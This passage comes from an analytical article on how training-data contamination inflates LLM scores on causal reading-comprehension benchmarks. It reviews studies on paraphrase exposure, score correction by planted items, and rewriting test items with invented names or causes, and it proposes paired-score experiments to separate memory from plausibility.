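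Variety in the training text seems to help more when the text states a fact than when it poses a question. The larger Hubble model recalled details from invented biographies better after training on many paraphrases than on many exact copies, at least when the prompt gave only the person's name. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 invented facts one after another. It then correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 when trained on varied examples, compared with 2.9% when trained on one repeated statement.

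*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating a text helped for about 20 exposures and then did harm, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. The advantage of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it largely disappeared when each training step included more unrelated text. If these findings carry over to news, a model could learn an event's cause more reliably from a dozen differently worded reports than from a dozen copies of one report.

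*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest experiment to a test on news. GPT-4o wrote news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts and other documents about fictional events, along with questions about them. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. They then trained existing models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, and left the questions out of the training data. Accuracy on four-option questions rose, and larger models gained more. Structured lists of the same facts helped least, even though the models memorised them quickly.

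But accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events whose documents the researchers had left out of training. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's fiction tends to be like, or these events may have overlapped with those in the training documents. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole gain would have looked like memory of facts. Only the extra gain on events in the training documents is good evidence of such memory.

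### Correcting a score instead of deleting items

Developers could plant items on purpose to measure how much contamination inflates a score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried this with the Hubble models. For each question *i*, they estimate the probability *pᵢ* that it was in the training data and the probability *cᵢ* that the model would have answered it correctly otherwise. With *yᵢ* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score over *n* questions is

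corrected score = (1/n) Σ [pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ].

A correct answer with *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5 counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a point. Deleting suspect items gives the right score only if contamination is unrelated to difficulty. If the leaked items were mostly hard, deleting them leaves an easier test and a score that is too high.

Ten planted items were enough to calibrate *p*, and Wikipedia passages often worked even when the test used something else. But the estimates of *p* came from membership tests, which were close to guessing for items planted once (AUC 0.52 to 0.56) and nearly perfect only for items planted 64 or more times. The method also needs the developer's cooperation and items that the model has certainly not seen.

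### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures how adding real Wikipedia or news passages to a model's training data affects its scores on causal questions about them. *PASTA* (2026) used similar text. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 paraphrases of each of 128 Japanese news articles published after the model's cutoff. But its aim was to update the model's knowledge, its articles were about culture and entertainment, and its questions were not specifically causal.

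An experiment to fill the gap could go as follows:

1. Collect 5,000 real stories from after the end of an open training corpus. Mark a cause-effect pair in each, have people check the labels, and write a METER-style question. Include both ordinary causes and incidental ones like the permit trouble.
2. Assign the stories at random to 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies. Within each group that gets copies, use the original passage for some stories, retellings for others, and the finished question and answer for the rest.
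3. Spread the copies through the pretraining of a model large enough to do well on such questions, then give it the usual later training.
4. Ask every question both with and without the passage, and compare each group with the stories that had no copies.

With 1,000 stories per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be at most about 4 points, but it would be larger for comparisons between forms of text. The scores without the passage would show how much exposure a model needs to remember a cause. The scores with the passage matter more to a benchmark maker because they would show how much exposure inflates the published result. That effect could be small even if the model remembers much of what it saw, since a strong model can find most stated causes by reading the passage.

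A first attempt could use the Hubble models and would need no new training run. The team has published the models and the inserted Wikipedia passages, with the number of copies of each. Someone could write causal questions about those passages and compare the 8B model that trained on them with the otherwise identical one that didn't.

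## Replacing real names and events with invented ones

A benchmark maker who suspects that models remember an item can rewrite it instead of dropping it. The new passage keeps the structure of the original but has invented people, places, dates or events, so remembering the real ones no longer gives the answer.

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) applied this idea to news from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Daily Mail wrote about curing cancer so often that a simple word-prediction program could guess that the thing being cured was "cancer" without reading the article. The researchers therefore replaced all names with markers such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers every time they loaded an article. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that the reading models of the day did worse on all five datasets tested when people and places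 had new names.

### Rewriting the Godflesh item

Changing the names is easier than changing the events. Godflesh could become Marrowfen, Brooklyn could become Tolvane, and the tour could move from 1991 to 1988. In the new passage, Marrowfen would miss its first concert because of permit issues. The band's name could no longer prompt a model to recall the real tour. But the correct answer is still permit issues, so a model that recognises the story anyway can answer from memory. A model could also answer correctly by assuming that foreign bands often have trouble with permits.

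Changing the cause prevents both. Suppose Marrowfen misses the concert because a burst pipe floods the venue. Permit trouble can then be one of the wrong options, and a model that picks it hasn't followed the passage. If the band is still called Godflesh, the altered passage also contradicts what the model may remember, which makes the test harder. METER's counterfactual questions alter causes too, but Li and colleagues put the change in the question and leave the passage as it is.

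### MemoReason

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, measured the effect of such changes on recent models. They started with 100 texts on famous topics such as the Apollo program, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and rewrote them in four steps:

1. Mark the names, numbers and dates in the text and give each one of 14 types, such as person, place or award.
2. Write rules that the replacements must obey. If a report counts 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and nobody may live to 800.
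3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 invent names, and search Wikipedia and the web to make sure that they don't exist. A program picks numbers and dates that satisfy the rules.
4. Produce ten versions of each text, all with the same 12 questions.

Claude also drafted the annotations, rules and questions. Fifteen people then spent about 200 hours checking them and had to intervene in almost half of the questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when given the text.

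| Model | Real details | Invented details | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 2.8 |

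All nine models did worse with invented details, though the drops for Gemma and Llama may be due to chance. The much larger figure in the abstract, "up to 15.7%", comes from one small model on one group of 100 questions, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

The size of the drop depended on whether the correct answer had changed. On reasoning questions with new answers, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. When the answer stayed the same, results ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 1.5-point gain.

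MemoReason's questions aren't specifically causal, but those whose answer the text states outright are the closest to METER's plain cause-and-effect questions. On these, models lost at most 3.3 points when the answer stayed the same, as in the Marrowfen item with permit trouble, and 1.9 to 9.3 points when it changed, as with the flood. If the same held for METER, new names alone would hardly change its scores.

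Only about 1% to 3% of models' wrong answers to altered reasoning questions matched the real answer. This is weak evidence against memory, the obvious explanation for the drop, because with all the names changed, nothing in the text points to the original. But the rate was no higher than about 3% when Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, a test they ran on four models. Recent models therefore seldom give a remembered fact instead of the one in the text. Memory could still help with the real text, by confirming an uncertain answer.

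If memory caused the drops, they might also be larger for names that are common in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names appear in the public training text of OLMo 3 7B Think and found no such pattern (correlation −0.10). But all 100 topics are famous, so the test could easily have missed it.

The gap may also exist because rewriting damages the text. One example asks how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" and the founding of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", which the passage calls a semi-presidential system. The original is evidently Wikipedia's introduction to France, where the Fifth Republic is the semi-presidential system. A council isn't a system of government, so the new version is harder to follow. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9. The correct answer for the rewritten passage is 11, and the answer for France is 14 (from 1944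 to 1958), so the model made a mistake without falling back on French history. The Wikipedia text has no flaws of this kind, so any that the checkers missed in the rewritten text would widen the gap.

### Studies in which invented names did no harm

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) converted text in the opposite direction, from invented names to real ones. They took connected facts from Wikidata, gave everything an invented name, and had a language model write more than 6,000 articles about the resulting world. They then swapped in the real names to make a matching set, so any awkwardness from the conversion would be in the real version.

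Without the articles, six models had F1 scores of about 20 out of 100 on questions that combined several real facts, and close to zero on the invented equivalents. Given the right articles, they did as well or better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names distract models by bringing in outside knowledge. The direction of the conversion may also explain part of the disagreement with MemoReason. The wording may explain part of it too, because MemoReason's real texts are Wikipedia's own, which a model may have memorized, while both versions in SynthWorlds were newly written.

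Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *CausalityCheck*, report that invented vocabulary makes causal questions easier for models. They took questions from CausalProbe-2024 and had GPT-5 write several versions of each. In a question about journalists who exaggerate the powers of artificial intelligence, the only change in the invented version is that "artificial intelligence" becomes "synthetica cognita". Other versions reword the passage or add irrelevant material. All 18 models scored higher with the invented term than their average on the other versions, by 1.9 to 12.6 points for the seven general-purpose models. The researchers argue that familiar terms invite stereotyped inferences from training data, while an invented term makes the model attend to the passage.

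Those scores are averages over four tasks. The table separates them and compares the original items with the invented versions.

| Task (original → invented term) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the causal question | 100 → 99.4 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 100 → 98.4 | 100 → 100 |
| Judge whether the passage allows an answer | 87.2 → 83.9 | 90.9 → 82.9 | 85.2 → 76.4 | 86.4 → 78.7 |
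| Judge whether a causal chain is right | 60.1 → 54.4 | 48.4 → 48.1 | 49.6 → 49.0 | 48.1 → 93.1 |
| Give one of four verdicts on an answer | 36.1 → 60.3 | 29.9 → 49.6 | 29.1 → 48.4 | 44.2 → 51.9 |

Scores on the causal questions were already near 100. For the first three models, the whole gain comes from the verdicts, which are phrases such as "correct but prone to error". The human annotators agreed least on this task, and one printed item has a verdict that isn't among the four. A 20-point jump here could easily come from how GPT-5 wrote the items or which ones passed the screening.

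Claude's gain comes mostly from judging causal chains, where its score nearly doubled. Li, Duo and colleagues suggest that Claude avoids negative conclusions about AI and that the invented term removes this reluctance. That could explain the gain on items about AI, but not a 45-point jump across a set of general news.

Some replacements also went wrong. In one item, the question asks about "SC", short for synthetica cognita, but the passage still says "artificial intelligence", yet the answer key marks the question as answerable. A model that correctly labels it unanswerable would be marked wrong, so errors like this may account for some of the lower scores in the second row.

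CausalityCheck is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar text is easier to reason about. It is also evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text is always harder, since one strange term in a short passage made almost no difference to results on plain causal questions. MemoReason replaced dozens of details at once in longer texts, and the strongest model still lost only 3.4 points.

### When the new cause is hard to believe

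A flood is a believable reason for missing a concert. If the reason in the new passage were excellent ticket sales, a model might reject the right option because it makes no sense. The model's low score would then reflect a conflict with general knowledge, but someone could easily mistake it for poor reasoning.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that this conflict can matter a lot. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were given a premise, then asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would score 50%.

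| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits general knowledge | Heavy rain causes floods. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts general knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |

The model has to do more on these questions than on METER's, because it must combine the premise with its own knowledge. A model that answers No about the cacti may have rejected the premise as absurd. The drop should be smaller when a passage states the whole causal link.

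It doesn't necessarily disappear, though. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, wrote stories that state every causal link. In one, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier and sharpens her mind. GPT-4o did poorly on questions about stories with unusual links like these and well on stories with ordinary ones. But when the researchers had it write out the whole causal chain and took the answers from that, it did about equally well on both. GPT-4o could evidently find the links in the text, but often didn't use them when it answered directly.

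*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on logical arguments, some of which conflicted with general knowledge, for example by treating pigs as birds. The models averaged 72% on arguments that fit general knowledge and 58% on those that conflicted with it. Asking a model first whether the conclusion was true in reality cut the gap from 14 points to 7. A causal benchmark could add the same step to its altered items. If the score rises, part of the original difficulty came from the conflict with general knowledge.

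Joishy and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the effect may be smaller in newer models. MemoReason includes texts in which only some of the details are invented, so they mix real and false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with four fifths of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Most of the other models tested this way also scored slightly higher with all the details replaced, always by less than a point. These results give little sign that conflict between real and false facts makes the task much harder, but the false facts were mostly names, dates and quantities, not absurd causes.

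### Limits of rewriting

Renaming is least effective for the events that models know well. A passage about a former prime minister shot with a homemade gun during a campaign speech is recognisably about Shinzo Abe under any name. Tighidet and colleagues softened some telltale descriptions, such as "the greatest sprinter", but in a causal item the telltale detail is often the cause itself, which a names-only version has to keep. Embedding searches like those used to find paraphrases could flag versions that stay too close to the original. Obscure stories like the Godflesh tour are much easier to disguise, but models are also less likely to have memorised them.

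The choice of names can matter too. *Beyond Math* (2024) describes replacing the characters in a story with placeholders (Sheldon becomes P0), with ordinary names from the same culture (Sheldon becomes Andrew), or with names from a different culture. Placeholders make a passage look like a test, and ordinary names may belong to someone the model has read about. MemoReason's invented names include "Tarvien Molquesp", which sounds like a fantasy character, although the instructions to Claude ruled out fantasy-style spellings. A model may read a passage with such names as fiction. Running the same items with two kinds of name would show whether the choice affects the score.

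Changing a cause usually means changing more than one sentence. If hail destroys the aircraft in the crash report, the steep bank to the left and the impact beside the runway no longer fit. MemoReason's rules keep totals and dates consistent, but a causal benchmark would also need rules about what each cause leads to. More rewriting also leaves less of the real source. Wikipedia and news are useful partly because they contain causes that nobody would think to invent, and a language model asked to make up a band's tour would probably produce something more conventional than permit trouble.

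A model may also score higher on variants that it or a related model wrote. GPT-5 wrote the variants in CausalityCheck and was among the models tested. Li, Duo and colleagues argue that this did not decisively affect the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. But Claude's lead depends on an unusual score of 93% on one version of one task. If it had scored 48% there, as it did on the other versions, its overall score would have been about 68.6% instead of 71.4%, and GPT-5.1 would have led with 70.9%. In MemoReason, Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. But Sonnet also came first on the real texts, and its score fell by the same amount as GPT-OSS-120B's when the invented names replaced the real ones.

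### Reading paired scores

As Gu and colleagues point out, a low score on invented items alone could mean either that the reasoning is too hard or that the model lacks background knowledge it normally uses. Scores on matching real items help, but the gap between the two scores can also mislead. Llama 3.1 8B has one of the smallest gaps in MemoReason but also one of the lowest scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.4 points, but its error rate rose by a factor of 1.8, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

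The gap is also a net figure, because some changes cancel out. Claude was right with real details and wrong with invented ones on 5.3% of all pairs, and the reverse on 1.9%, which leaves the 3.4-point gap. Some of these changes must be chance, since any edit to a text can tip an uncertain answer, so testing several versions of each item gives a more reliable result than testing one.

To separate memory from plausibility, a benchmark maker could write four versions of each item. The scores here are invented.

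| | Original cause (permits) | Changed cause (flood) |
|---|---|---|
| Real name (Godflesh) | A = 96% | B = 90% |
| Invented name (Marrowfen) | C = 94% | D = 92% |

The model has no memory of Marrowfen, so C − D measures how much harder the flood version is for other reasons, such as being less plausible. A − B includes the same difference plus the effect of memory, which gives

memory effect = (A − B) − (C − D) = 6 − 2 = 4 points.

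If strange names make a passage harder to read, they should lower C and D about equally, so the effect cancels out. The 4 points include both how much memory helps on the true passage and how much it hurts on the altered one. A fifth version, with an invented name and an absurd cause, would measure the effect of plausibility separately. Its score could be subtracted from D's, and memory of the real tour would not affect the difference.

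The calculation assumes that the model doesn't recognise Godflesh under the new name. If it does, memory also raises C relative to D, and the estimate is too low. The tester could ask the model which real event a renamed passage describes and analyse the recognised items separately. If answers changed between versions as often as Claude's did in MemoReason, the margin of error on the memory effect would be a little over 4 points with 300 items and about 1 point with all 4,145 METER passages.
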